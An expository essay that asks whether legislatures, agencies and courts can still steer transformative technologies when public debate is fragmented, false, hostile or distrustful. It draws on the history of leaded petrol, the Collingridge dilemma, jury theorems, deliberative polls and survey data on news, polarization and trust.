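# Can collective institutions still steer transformative technologies when public deliberation is degraded?

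## What does it mean to steer a technology?

Societies govern technology through collective institutions. Legislatures pass laws, agencies write and enforce the detailed rules, courts settle disputes over both, and treaty bodies let states make binding commitments to one another. The stakes are highest for transformative technologies, which can change economic, military or social life on a large scale. Examples include nuclear fission, genetic engineering and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). All these institutions draw on public debate for information and support, and researchers disagree about whether they can still do their work when that debate is poor.

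Steering a technology means noticing that it needs a decision, making that decision collectively, enforcing it, and revising it when it proves wrong. A legislature that examines a technology and leaves it alone, for reasons it can later reconsider, has also steered it. Separate bodies usually carry out the four tasks, and a country can be good at one and poor at another.

### The four tasks in the case of leaded petrol

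Leaded petrol is a small example with a complete history. Lead was added to the fuel of a transformative technology, the motor car. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), chemists at a General Motors laboratory in Ohio found in December 1921 that a compound named tetraethyl lead stopped engine "knock", the damaging vibration caused by burning low-grade petrol.

Scientists noticed the danger of leaded petrol almost immediately. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes how the chemistry professor Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. (Needleman was one of the researchers who later fought the industry over lead.) When the surgeon general asked General Motors about the risk, its chemist Thomas Midgley replied that the firm had considered the matter seriously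 but had no experimental data. About a dozen workers at the plants making the additive then died. New York State banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the surgeon general called a conference in Washington, which lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted there that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government recognised the harm.

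An expert committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban and urged the government to pay for long-term research. The Public Health Service never did that research, and for the next forty years the additive's makers funded all the studies. The subject regained attention only in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson, an outsider to the field, published evidence that industry had raised the lead in human bodies to hundreds of times its natural level. Senator Edmund Muskie held hearings the following year.

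Congress made the first, general decision in its 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1972 the agency proposed limits on lead in petrol and held hearings in three cities, but it had still not decided by October 1973, when an environmental group's lawsuit led a court to give it thirty days. EPA (1973) then announced a falling ceiling on the average lead content of each refinery's petrol, starting at 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975. Manufacturers sued, and a panel of D.C. Circuit judges struck the limits down, but the full court restored them. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the majority held that the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without first proving actual harm.

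The EPA enforced the rule by checking refineries' quarterly averages. Drivers were harder to police. EPA (1985) reported that 16 percent of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded. Partly for that reason, the agency had raised its forecast of lead use in 1988 from 21.4 billion grams to 35.7 billion, and it cut the limit from 1.10 grams per leaded gallon to 0.10. A ban on the remaining sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in January 1996. By then, according to EPA (1996), lead levels in American children's blood had fallen by 70 percent.

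### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge offered a general explanation for such delays, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life people could control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy 1996) explains his example of the car. In 1908 designers could have changed it easily, but nobody could foresee air pollution or lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but the car had become very hard to change.

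Collingridge thought technologies become hard to change mainly because of entrenchment. Other technologies are built around the first, so changing one means changing many. Investment makes change harder, especially when the equipment is large, slow to build and dependent on special infrastructure, because changing course then means writing off more money. Competitors also race to improve the established design and stop exploring others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, puts more emphasis on politics, arguing that groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control. All of this happened with lead in petrol. By 1976 about 90 percent of American petrol contained it, and a large industry supplied it. Needleman recalled a DuPont scientist telling him over dinner that the company's economists expected petrol sales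 to level off, so it would not spend $100 million looking for a safer additive.

The other half of the dilemma, early ignorance, fits the case badly. Henderson foresaw the course of events in 1925. Engineers also knew of an alternative. In 1921 Midgley had driven to a meeting in Indianapolis on a blend containing 30 percent alcohol and praised the fuel to his colleagues, though it was expensive. Four years later he and his superior publicly denied that any substitute for lead existed. Regulators lacked independent research. Collingridge had seen this too, and Genus and Stirling describe what he called the "Kehoe problem", the domination of a field by a few experts. Robert Kehoe was the industry-funded toxicologist whose work set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure to lead. How much a society knows about a technology early on therefore depends partly on who funds the research.

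Collingridge still thought some control was possible. Since mistakes are certain, he advised societies to prefer decisions they can correct, where people discover an error quickly and cheaply and can undo it before it does much damage. He recommended keeping several options open, favouring small units and low fixed costs, moving in small steps and exposing experts to criticism. He admitted that this flexibility is expensive, and Croy objects that nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. An engineer in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring a kind of pollution that no one had yet imagined, and under complete ignorance there is no reason to prefer one path to another. But Croy adds that ignorance is rarely complete, and that developers should make sure at least some of the options they pursue are correctable. This advice would have helped with lead. Ethyl, the company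 that sold the additive, refused to supply wholesalers who dealt in alcohol blends, and by the time the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1940, the main alcohol brand had closed.

The record since 1980 is also evidence against the bleakest reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial democracies have been remarkably successful at managing environmental and safety risks, largely because new machines tend to cause harm through pollutants and energy flows that scientists already understand. The article predicts more trouble with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits AI much better than it fits a fuel additive.

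Technological determinism is the more radical position that nobody steers technology, which develops by its own logic while society adapts to it. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who matched the hand-mill with feudal lords and the steam-mill with industrial capitalists. A milder version accepts that people make choices but holds that those who turn down a useful technology lose out to economic and military competitors. Leaded petrol reached every country on Earth, as a determinist would expect, but countries gave it up at very different times. Wilson and Horrocks found that New Zealand took more than two decades to remove it despite local research on the harm to children. In 2002, 117 countries still used it, and Algeria stopped selling it only in 2021. The chemistry was the same everywhere, so it can't explain the spread in dates.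 Old refineries explain some of it, and political decisions explain a good part of the rest.

### Public deliberation and its four faults

Public deliberation is the exchange of reasons and evidence among citizens, media and officials before and after collective decisions. Institutions rely on it for several purposes, which the history of leaded gasoline illustrates. It helps outsiders spot problems. *New York Times* reporters uncovered more than 300 poisonings at a single DuPont plant, though they struggled to get facts out of companies and hospitals. It also lets opponents test each other's claims, as Kehoe and Patterson did when they testified a week apart before Muskie's subcommittee. Finally, it helps the parties find terms they can accept. After hearing from refiners, the EPA delayed its timetable by a year, changed its averaging method and gave small refineries two extra years.

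The last service is to get the losers to accept the result. Political scientists call a decision legitimate when people accept it as rightfully made, which is hardest for those who lost. The lead industry appealed as far as the Supreme Court and lost, and the amount of lead going into American petrol halved between 1976 and 1980. Courts probably did more than debate to cause that drop. In *Verification, deliberation, accountability*, Higgins argues that democracy works only when people can see the three processes in the title at work and trust them.

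Deliberation is degraded when fragmentation, falsehood, hostility between groups, or distrust of sources weakens it. Each of these faults can occur without the others, though commentators often treat them as one problem.

A false belief can persist even when the public is united and trusting. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, which it declared "entirely safe". For some 35 years after the 1926 committee report, lead almost disappeared as a public health issue. Americans shared the false belief that leaded petrol was safe, and their trust in the authorities that endorsed it helped the belief persist.

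Distrust can do damage even when the information is sound. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* argues that good information is easier than ever to produce and spread, but achieves little unless the people who receive it respond. Distrust may also be reasonable. Anyone who had followed Kehoe's career had cause to doubt the next official assurance. Genus and Stirling cite a House of Lords report from 2000 that recognised British citizens' distrust of established science after a series of technological controversies.

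Fragmentation is the division of the public into audiences that see different sources and topics. If half of a country followed only local news and the other half only national politics, a warning about petrol might reach one half and never become a national concern, even if every report were accurate and neither half disliked the other. Hostility is a separate problem. Its partisan form is affective polarization, the dislike of people who support the other party, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Two parties could read the same newspaper and accept the same blood tests, and one could still vote down a limit on lead because the other would get the credit.

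Fragmentation, hostility and distrust need different remedies. Fact-checking, for example, does not help two camps that already agree on the facts. Each fault also needs its own measurement, because one can grow worse while another improves. Fragmentation mostly makes it harder to notice problems, and hostility mostly makes it harder to decide what to do about them. Distrust can undo enforcement wherever a rule depends on the cooperation of millions of people.

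### Epistemic security

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes by which it produces, shares and uses reliable information. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) sets out the idea, based on a series of workshops in which participants worked through fictional but plausible crises to find where threats to information would delay a response. The report identifies four pressures: hostile or careless people can now interfere with decisions more easily, an abundance of information divides people's attention, insular communities reject whatever challenges their views, and audiences find it harder to judge which sources deserve trust. Scenarios can show how a failure might unfold, but they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

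The emphasis is on timely collective action. A society may work out the truth about an epidemic too late, or too unevenly, to act together. The Star's *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022) gives the strong form of the worry, that even if it were clear how to save the world, a degraded information ecosystem could prevent it from happening. Later work has continued to focus on crises. Demos, a British think tank, has run similar exercises with a centre at the Alan Turing Institute, and *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023) adds that a society needs more security as the risks it faces rise.

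The concept also covers slow hazards. American science did correct itself on lead, but by 1973 cars were emitting about 200,000 tonnes of it a year. But the concept covers only part of deliberation. If two camps agree on every fact and still refuse to deal with each other, better information will not solve their problem.

### What would count as evidence

A law by itself is weak evidence of steering, because an industry may have been about to do what the law requires. Leaded petrol is a good test, because a company that had launched the lead additive later had its own reason to remove it. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but are ruined by lead. It adopted them to comply with the Clean Air Act, so the law gave it that reason. Despite lawsuits from the lead industry, the EPA also imposed separate health limits that covered the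 leaded petrol older cars still burned. Between 1976 and 1980 the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent.

The kind of evidence to look for is a decision that changed what people did, despite objections from someone able to resist, and had results that show up in independent measurements. Correcting a mistake also counts, as when the EPA found its 1982 forecast wrong and tightened the rule.

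Evidence of failure would include credible warnings that no public body investigates, acknowledged problems on which no body can reach a decision either way, rules that firms break without penalty, and rules that survive long after their defects are plain. Delay is also evidence of failure, but how much it matters depends on the harm. Needleman and Gee count 50 to 70 years between Henderson's warning and the phase-out in America and Europe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts controls that lag and then catch up as a success only where nature can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible change. Control of a technology that could do irreversible damage within a few years would have to meet a much stricter standard.

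Blaming a failure on degraded deliberation also requires separating it from other causes. The long delay in acting on lead began decades before social media, and the chief obstacle was the lead industry's control over research money. Voting rules that let a minority block a law can cause similar delays, and so can rivalry between states that fear falling behind. These causes sometimes overlap with poor public debate, as when the lead industry's funding delayed action largely by keeping false claims untested. To separate them, a researcher needs either to compare similar institutions facing similar technologies with public debate in better and worse condition, or to trace how a particular fault stopped a particular decision.

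## Do good collective decisions need good public debate?

Degraded deliberation can explain a failure to steer a technology only if better deliberation would have helped. Many theorists think it would, and they have proposed several ways that discussion among citizens might improve decisions. Sceptics answer that most citizens have never known much about policy, and that governments have coped despite this.

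### A rising requirement

In 2023 Seger argued that efforts to prevent global catastrophes should prioritize epistemic security. The argument rests on a "threshold level of epistemic security", the level a society needs to prepare for and respond to the risks it faces. If the threshold rises, a society can fall below it even if its newspapers, parties and habits of trust do not change. The argument therefore does not assume that public debate is in an especially bad state or will soon get much worse.

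A society copes as long as its capacity is at least as great as the requirement. Time is a rough way to picture both. Suppose a country needs ten years to get from the first credible warning about a technology to an enforced rule. It has twenty years to spare if the harm takes thirty years to become irreversible, but acts five years too late if the harm takes only five. The United States took 48 years to get from Henderson's warning about leaded petrol to the EPA's first limits, and it could still change course then.

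*Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, an account by the Stanford research centre CISAC of the conference where Seger presented the paper, lists three parts of capacity: access to information, a safe environment for it to circulate in, and recipients' ability to judge it. An example Seger gave in International Security Journal helps distinguish capacity from requirement. In 2017 two men shouting on a London Underground platform, together with false reports of gunfire on Twitter, set off a stampede among Christmas shoppers at Oxford Circus. A public with the same capacity, and so just as prone to rumour, would do far more damage if the false report concerned a nuclear strike, so the requirement would be much higher.

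Seger has since argued that capacity is also under pressure. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger 2026) describes epistemic security as "ever more difficult to defend" because of realistic fakes and growing distrust of government and the news media. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger 2026) adds British cases. In 2019, WhatsApp rumours about Metro Bank led customers to withdraw their money although the bank was solvent. A falling share price had made the rumours believable. Before the Southport riots of 2024, officials were slow to release information about an attack, and invented stories about the attacker spread in its place. Both cases show how fast people can act on falsehoods, but they don't show that capacity has fallen, since rumours caused bank runs and riots long before the internet.

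The threshold argument cannot be tested if researchers use the outcome to infer how good public debate needed to be, because every failure then confirms that the debate fell short. A fair test would set the requirement in advance, perhaps from how fast the harm spreads, whether anyone can undo it and how many people must cooperate to stop it. If the argument is right, societies with equally good debate should fail more often with technologies that are faster and less reversible. The argument would also be wrong if control of such technologies turned out to depend on a few officials and engineers, because the public's knowledge would then matter little however great the danger. Societies can also lower the requirement. Collingridge's advice to favour small units and low fixed costs does this by giving a poorly informed public more time to discover its mistakes.

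### What independent sources are worth

Seger's argument assumes that better information leads to better decisions. The French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows precisely one way this could happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states its conditions. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and the votes are statistically independent. As the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), the majority's chance of being right rises and approaches certainty. The votes behave like tosses of a coin slightly biased towards the correct option, which is more likely to come up in most of the tosses as their number increases.

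If 105 voters are each independently right with probability 0.55, the majority is right about 85 percent of the time. A majority needs 53 voters. The probability that exactly k are right is the number of ways of choosing k people from 105, multiplied by 0.55^k × 0.45^(105−k). Adding this up for every k from 53 to 105 gives 0.848.

Now suppose the voters form five blocks of 21, and everyone in a block votes as that block's newspaper recommends. The five newspapers are independent, and each is right with probability 0.55. Individual voters are as accurate as before, but the majority is right only when at least three of the five newspapers are. That probability is 10(0.55³)(0.45²) + 5(0.55⁴)(0.45) + 0.55⁵, or 0.593.

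| How 105 voters form their opinions | Chance that each voter or source is right (percent) | Chance that the majority is right (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 55 | 84.8 |
| From 21 sources, in equal blocks | 55 | 67.9 |
| From 5 sources, in equal blocks | 55 | 59.3 |
| From 2 sources, in unequal camps | 55 | 55.0 |
| From 5 sources, in equal blocks | 45 | 40.7 |
| Independently | 45 | 15.2 |

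Fragmentation can therefore help. If an audience that reads five newspapers spreads out across 21 independent ones, the majority becomes more reliable, provided the new sources are nearly as accurate as the old. The gain vanishes if their accuracy drops below about 52.5 percent. A split into two camps, each following one source, is much worse, because the larger camp always wins and is right only as often as its source. Greater accuracy can also make up for having fewer sources. If five newspapers were each right 71 percent of the time, the majority would be about as reliable as one formed by 105 independent people who were each right 55 percent of the time.

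In the last two rows, people are slightly more likely to be wrong than right. When they judge independently, the majority is wrong 85 percent of the time, because a large independent electorate magnifies whatever tendency its members have. The majority is wrong less often when people rely on a few shared sources.

Real voters are never fully independent. A secret ballot keeps them from copying each other, but they still share evidence, language and assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version of the theorem that allows for this, developed by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann. Suppose the available evidence points to the right answer on 70 percent of questions, where each voter is right with probability 0.6, and misleads on the other 30 percent, where each is right with probability 0.4. A huge electorate will be right on almost all of the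 first group and wrong on almost all of the second, so adding more voters can't raise its accuracy above 70 percent. Between 1926 and 1965, when nearly all the evidence on leaded petrol came from its makers, a larger electorate would have been no better at spotting the danger.

In this model, if the five blocks read one another's newspapers and everyone voted with the majority of the five papers, each voter's accuracy would rise from 55 to 59 percent, but the group's accuracy would stay at 59. The vote would be unanimous, which might make the result easier to accept. Discussion improves the group's accuracy when people also learn which sources deserve more weight or find new evidence.

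The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, and some critics deny that political questions do. The question of whether lead in the air harms children clearly has one. But how much drivers should pay to prevent that harm also depends on values, so only people who accept that some answers about values are better than others can apply the theorem to it.

### Agreeing on what a dispute is about

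Policy on a technology usually involves more than two options, and majority voting can then fail to settle the choice even if every voter is perfectly informed. For example, a region may have to choose between coal, gas and wind power. A third of the voters rank coal first, gas second and wind last. Another third prefer gas, then wind, then coal. The remaining third prefer wind, then coal, then gas. Two thirds of voters then prefer coal to gas, two thirds prefer gas to wind, and two thirds prefer wind to coal, so whichever option the region adopts, two thirds would rather have the same alternative.

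Such a cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the chair puts coal against gas and then the winner against wind, wind wins. If the chair starts with gas against wind, coal wins. The problem isn't limited to majority voting. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List 2017) explains the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet five modest conditions: accept any set of individual rankings, produce a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to a third, and have no dictator. The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that "the will of the people" was an incoherent idea.

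John Dryzek and Christian List replied in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003) that deliberation can bring about conditions in which collective choices make sense. One such condition is that preferences are single-peaked, which means the options can be arranged on a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. The middle voter's favourite then beats every rival.

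In the energy example, the options fall naturally on a line from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive: coal, gas, wind. The third group's ranking doesn't fit this line because it puts gas, the middle option, last. If discussion persuades its members to see the question as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, and they move gas up to second place behind wind, then gas beats both coal and wind by two to one. The cycle disappears, although nobody has changed their first choice. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) distinguishes this "meta-level" agreement about what the dispute concerns from agreement about what to do.

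*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea with data from nine deliberative polls. In each, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, spends a weekend in moderated discussions and question sessions with experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. The polls covered thirteen questions, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and the Australian head of state. For each question, the researchers found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and calculated the share of participants it fitted.

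On average, that share rose by 10 percentage points. The largest gain, from 52 to 80 percent, was on whether the towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share tax revenue. Agreement on the best option fell slightly on average, so people were not simply converging on one answer. The gains were larger among participants who knew more at the end of the weekend. An experiment within the New Haven poll varied the order of two topics and showed that most of the improvement came from the discussions themselves.

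On the three questions that had already received heavy publicity, however, there was no average gain. Preferences on these were fairly orderly from the start, and while the better-informed participants moved closer to a common line, the less-informed moved away. Cycles may not be much of a threat anyway, as several researchers cited by List and colleagues have argued. In all thirteen cases, the participants had a majority winner even before they deliberated. Discussion changed which option won in eight of them, which probably affects policy more than protection from cycles does.

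Other theorists doubt that the mechanism would work outside a well-run weekend of deliberation. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that agreeing on what a dispute is about is very demanding and leaves little room for pluralism. Someone who opposes a gene-edited crop on religious grounds may refuse to place it on a line between risk and yield. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members revised their rankings after hearing the others. When members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to make previously consistent group preferences inconsistent. These were computer models, but they suggest that more talk could make a decision harder to reach in a hostile public.

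*The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory* (Mackie, 2006) describes the pluralist view that voting cycles are good for democracy. The usual reason is that no side loses permanently. This is a fair point about tax rates, which a new majority can change in a year, but it is weaker for power stations, which last for decades.

### Did voters ever know enough?

The American journalist Walter Lippmann thought that all such hopes assumed a kind of citizen who can't exist. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that people respond to simplified pictures of a world too large for them to know directly. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he argued that the public can't direct policy because nobody has time to master every public question. He thought the public could at most support or reject the insiders who do direct it, usually when their disagreements become public.

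In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels use decades of survey and election data to support this position, known as democratic realism. They argue that most people choose a party because of the social groups they belong to and then adopt its opinions, rather than choosing a party whose opinions they already share, as textbooks describe. They also argue that voters punish governments for events beyond anyone's control. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916, after which President Woodrow Wilson did unusually badly in beach communities. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later examined fatal shark attacks across American history and found little sign of such an effect. The evidence for group loyalty is much broader and does not depend on the shark example.

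If the realists are right, public reasoning never had a strong influence on policy, so today's fragmented and hostile debate cannot have broken the link between them. The history of lead gives the realists some support, since a few scientists, officials and judges did most to reverse the policy, though newspapers and open hearings helped them do it. Lippmann and his successors showed that the typical voter is poorly informed, but they did not settle how much officials gain from reporters, activists and scientists, who are not typical voters.

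Deliberative polls complicate both sides' arguments. Participants' scores on factual questions rose by about 22 points out of 100, so ordinary people can learn quickly. Realists can reply that participants had prepared briefings, trained moderators and a free weekend, which voters seldom have. List and colleagues also describe how preferences can become orderly without much thought, when people copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. If the public takes its cues this way, it will be as sensible as its leaders, and the quality of debate among party elites will matter more than that among citizens.

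### Landemore's reply

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore accepts that individual voters know little but argues that this doesn't make the group ignorant. Her argument rests on cognitive diversity, the different ways people interpret a problem and look for solutions. People get stuck at different points in a discussion, so one can often continue where another gives up, and their mistakes tend to cancel out when they vote. Landemore concludes that the many can be wiser than a few experts, so she rejects epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable.

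This reasoning draws on the economist Scott Page's work with Lu Hong. Page expresses the cancelling of errors as an identity: the squared error of a group's average guess equals the average of its members' squared errors minus the variance of their guesses. If the true figure is 20 and three people guess 10, 22 and 34, their squared errors are 100, 4 and 196, which average 100. The variance of the guesses is 96. The group's average guess is 22, which is close to the true figure even though two of its members guessed badly. Its squared error is 4, which equals 100 minus 96.

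This is a good answer to Lippmann, who inferred too much from the ignorance of individuals. It works less well against Achen and Bartels. If all three people had believed the same false report and guessed ten higher, the variance would stay at 96 but the group's squared error would rise to 144. Party loyalty causes this kind of error, because it leads millions of people to make the same mistakes. Landemore's defence therefore needs institutions that keep people from making the same errors, and her later work proposes assemblies of randomly chosen citizens.

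### Can one institution make up for another?

The argument so far has treated the public as a single group that talks and then votes. Since about 2010, many theorists have instead treated it as a system of legislatures, courts, media, protest movements, expert bodies and everyday conversation. Owen and Smith describe this as the latest of several turns in deliberative theory. An important early statement was an essay by Jane Mansbridge and seven colleagues in *Deliberative Systems*, a collection edited by Parkinson and Mansbridge. The collection's theme is a "division of deliberative labour", in which no single part has to do everything.

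Mansbridge and colleagues judge the system by whether it finds things out, fosters mutual respect and includes people as equals. A part that does badly on one of these counts can still help the whole. A one-sided campaign group breaks the rules of balanced discussion, but it may raise a danger that polite committees have ignored. An environmental group brought the lawsuit that made the EPA decide on lead.

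The essay also describes how systems fail. Their parts can be so closely tied that they repeat each other's mistakes, or so loosely connected that good reasons in one never reach another. One interest can dominate them all. Citizens and legislators can be so divided that they stop listening to the other side. Domination best describes the lead industry's long hold on research. There were many institutions, but almost none were independent. Under the jury theorem, an electorate with one newspaper has the same weakness.

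Owen and Smith object that a system could pass such a test with hardly any citizens deliberating, which may well trouble a democrat. For steering, a more practical worry is that compensation is easy to claim afterwards, because almost any failure in public debate can be matched with some court or committee that might have made up for it. Showing that compensation happened requires tracing the information from the part of the system that had it to the part that decided.

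### What each view predicts

If Seger's threshold argument is right, failures will cluster around fast, irreversible technologies, including in countries where surveys find trust and knowledge unchanged. Lippmann, Achen and Bartels give no reason to expect this. On their view, the quality of citizens' debate should explain very little about which countries steer technology well, after accounting for parties, organised interests and the competence of officials. Evidence that similar institutions facing the same technology did worse where public debate was worse would count heavily against this view.

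The jury theorem implies that factual mistakes should be worst where most people depend on one or two sources, however lively their arguments. Adding outlets should improve decisions if the new ones do their own reporting, but make no difference if they repeat each other. In Landemore's version, large, varied groups should also outperform small expert ones on complicated problems, though this advantage should shrink as people sort themselves into like-minded camps.

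The work on voting cycles implies that discussion does most to structure a disagreement while the subject is still obscure. For a new technology, that is the early years, when people know least about its effects, as Collingridge pointed out. If the public waits for evidence before debating the technology, political parties may already have taken sides.

If Mansbridge and colleagues are right, a decline in public debate in any one place, such as social media or local newspapers, should often do no visible harm to policy, because courts, agencies or campaigners take over the work. Serious failures should occur when several parts of the system go wrong at once, or when people who need a warning no longer trust the institution that gives it.

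## How degraded is public debate, and what part do platforms play?

Researchers measure the four faults of public debate separately, and the results vary a good deal by fault and by country. The United States supplies most of the data and is an extreme case on some measures, so American trends are a poor guide to other democracies.

### Fragmentation

The clearest change is in the supply of news. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports an annual count by Northwestern University's journalism school. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 American newspapers closed, leaving about 5,400, 40 percent fewer than in 2004. The number of counties with no local source of news rose by 26 to 238, or about one in thirteen counties. About 75 new outlets opened over the last year, most of them probably digital, like most recent start-ups.

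Newspaper employment has fallen faster than the number of newspapers. Fortune (2025), using figures from the previous year's count, put employment at about 365,000 in 2005 and 91,550 two decades later. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* cites official data that put it at 85,700 in December 2024 and a provisional 78,800 a year later. Avril Haines (2026), in *First Forum on Democratic Evolution*, describes similar losses abroad. Britain has lost 293 print newspapers since 2005, and 603 local news outlets closed in Canada between 2008 and 2025.

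Closures indicate how much reporting there is, not how divided its audience is. They remove independent sources, which the jury theorem treats as a loss, but they may also push readers towards the same few national outlets. Researchers measure division directly by tracking what people watch and read. In *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (2022), Daniel Muise and colleagues found that about 17 percent of Americans got their television news almost entirely from one political side, compared with about 4 percent for online news.

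The gap between people who follow the news and people who don't is wider. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, a survey of 48 countries and territories, 40 percent of respondents said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29 percent in 2017. The figure was 63 percent in Bulgaria and 11 percent in Japan.

### Falsehood

How much false content people see depends on what counts as false. Exposure is low under the narrowest definition, which covers only websites known for invented stories. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that such sites made up 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media consumption, mainly because most people spend little time on any kind of news. Nir Grinberg and colleagues studied Twitter during the 2016 US election and found that 1 percent of the users in their sample accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news sources.

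Ceren Budak and colleagues built on such findings in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024). They argue that commentators exaggerate average exposure to false content, and that it mostly reaches a fringe who seek it out because they already hold strong views. If so, removing it would change few minds. Haines cites research showing that falsehoods spread faster than truth on social media, but a story can spread fast and still reach few people outside that fringe.

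The main weakness of this argument is its narrow definition. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand examined links about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook. They used survey experiments to estimate how much each link changed willingness to be vaccinated, then multiplied that effect by the number of people who saw the link. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did little damage, because few people saw them. Vaccine-sceptical stories that nobody had flagged did about 46 times as much damage. Many were accurate but misleading reports from ordinary newspapers, such as one about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination.

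Lists of unreliable websites also leave out politicians. In polls after the 2020 election, most Republicans said that Joe Biden had not won legitimately, a claim they could hear from Donald Trump on any channel. A false story can also do harm with a small audience, as in the Southport riots, where only a few hundred people had to act on an invented story. The evidence for low exposure is good, but it covers only one kind of falsehood, probably not the most harmful.

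### Hostility

Survey researchers usually measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They measure hostility as the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro estimate that the American gap grew from about 27 points in 1978 to 56 in 2020.

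Among the twelve rich democracies compared, hostility between parties grew most in the United States. It grew more slowly in five others, including France and Canada, and shrank in six, including Germany, Sweden and Britain. Internet use rose steeply in all twelve. Hostility between parties is therefore a serious problem in the United States, but it is much less widespread than news avoidance or the loss of newspapers.

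### Distrust

In the United States, trust in the national government fell from 73 percent in 1958 to 24 percent in 2021, according to Haines. Polls compiled by the Pew Research Center show that most of that fall had happened by 1980, after the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, when trust was already below a third. It has since recovered and fallen again more than once. Trust in the news media has fallen more steadily. In Gallup polls from the 1970s, about 70 percent of Americans said they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the media, compared with 28 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure was 8 percent among Republicans and about half among Democrats.

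Haines describes a similar decline in political trust in Western Europe since the 1970s. In *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (2025), Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues combined more than 3,000 surveys from 143 countries and found a more mixed pattern. Across democracies, trust in parliaments fell by about nine percentage points between 1990 and 2019, but trust in the police rose by about thirteen, and trust in civil services and courts held up. This suggests that the parliaments that decide how to steer a technology may have lost more public confidence than the bodies that enforce those decisions.

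Distrust can also reduce the supply of facts. Haines describes a feedback loop in which people who distrust the government are less likely to answer its surveys, so official statistics become less reliable and the government has less with which to win back trust. Response rates have fallen in Britain since at least 2010. In 2023 the national statistics agency delayed its headline labour market figures because of doubts about their quality, and weeks later the regulator withdrew the official status of the survey behind them.

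### The case against platforms

Haines, a former US director of national intelligence, wrote the report after a meeting of academics and practitioners at Columbia University in February 2026. The participants broadly agreed that institutions that produce reliable knowledge are shrinking, that social media worsens division, and that hostile governments and other malicious groups can now interfere in debate cheaply. They did not agree on which of these problems matters most.

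Their case against social media starts with advertising. Platforms earn more from ads the longer people stay, so they rank posts by how likely users are to react. Anger, novelty and flattery of the reader's own group all attract reactions. Haines cites a finding that each moral and emotional word in a post increases sharing by 20 percent. Over time, each group sees more of what it already believes, along with the most extreme examples of the other side.

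The report describes gaps in this case. Haines accepts that researchers often cannot separate the effect of social media from other changes that happened at the same time, and that findings a few years old may no longer hold. One participant raised the realists' objection that people may vote based on party labels and daily experience, whatever they read.

The widest survey of the research supports parts of the case. It covered 496 articles found by September 2021 and recorded whether each link between digital media and politics looked good or bad for democracy. More use of digital media generally went with more political participation and, less consistently, with more knowledge and a more varied news diet. It also went with lower trust in institutions, more polarization and more support for populists. Most of the evidence was correlational, but the 24 articles with designs that could identify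 causes mostly had similar results.

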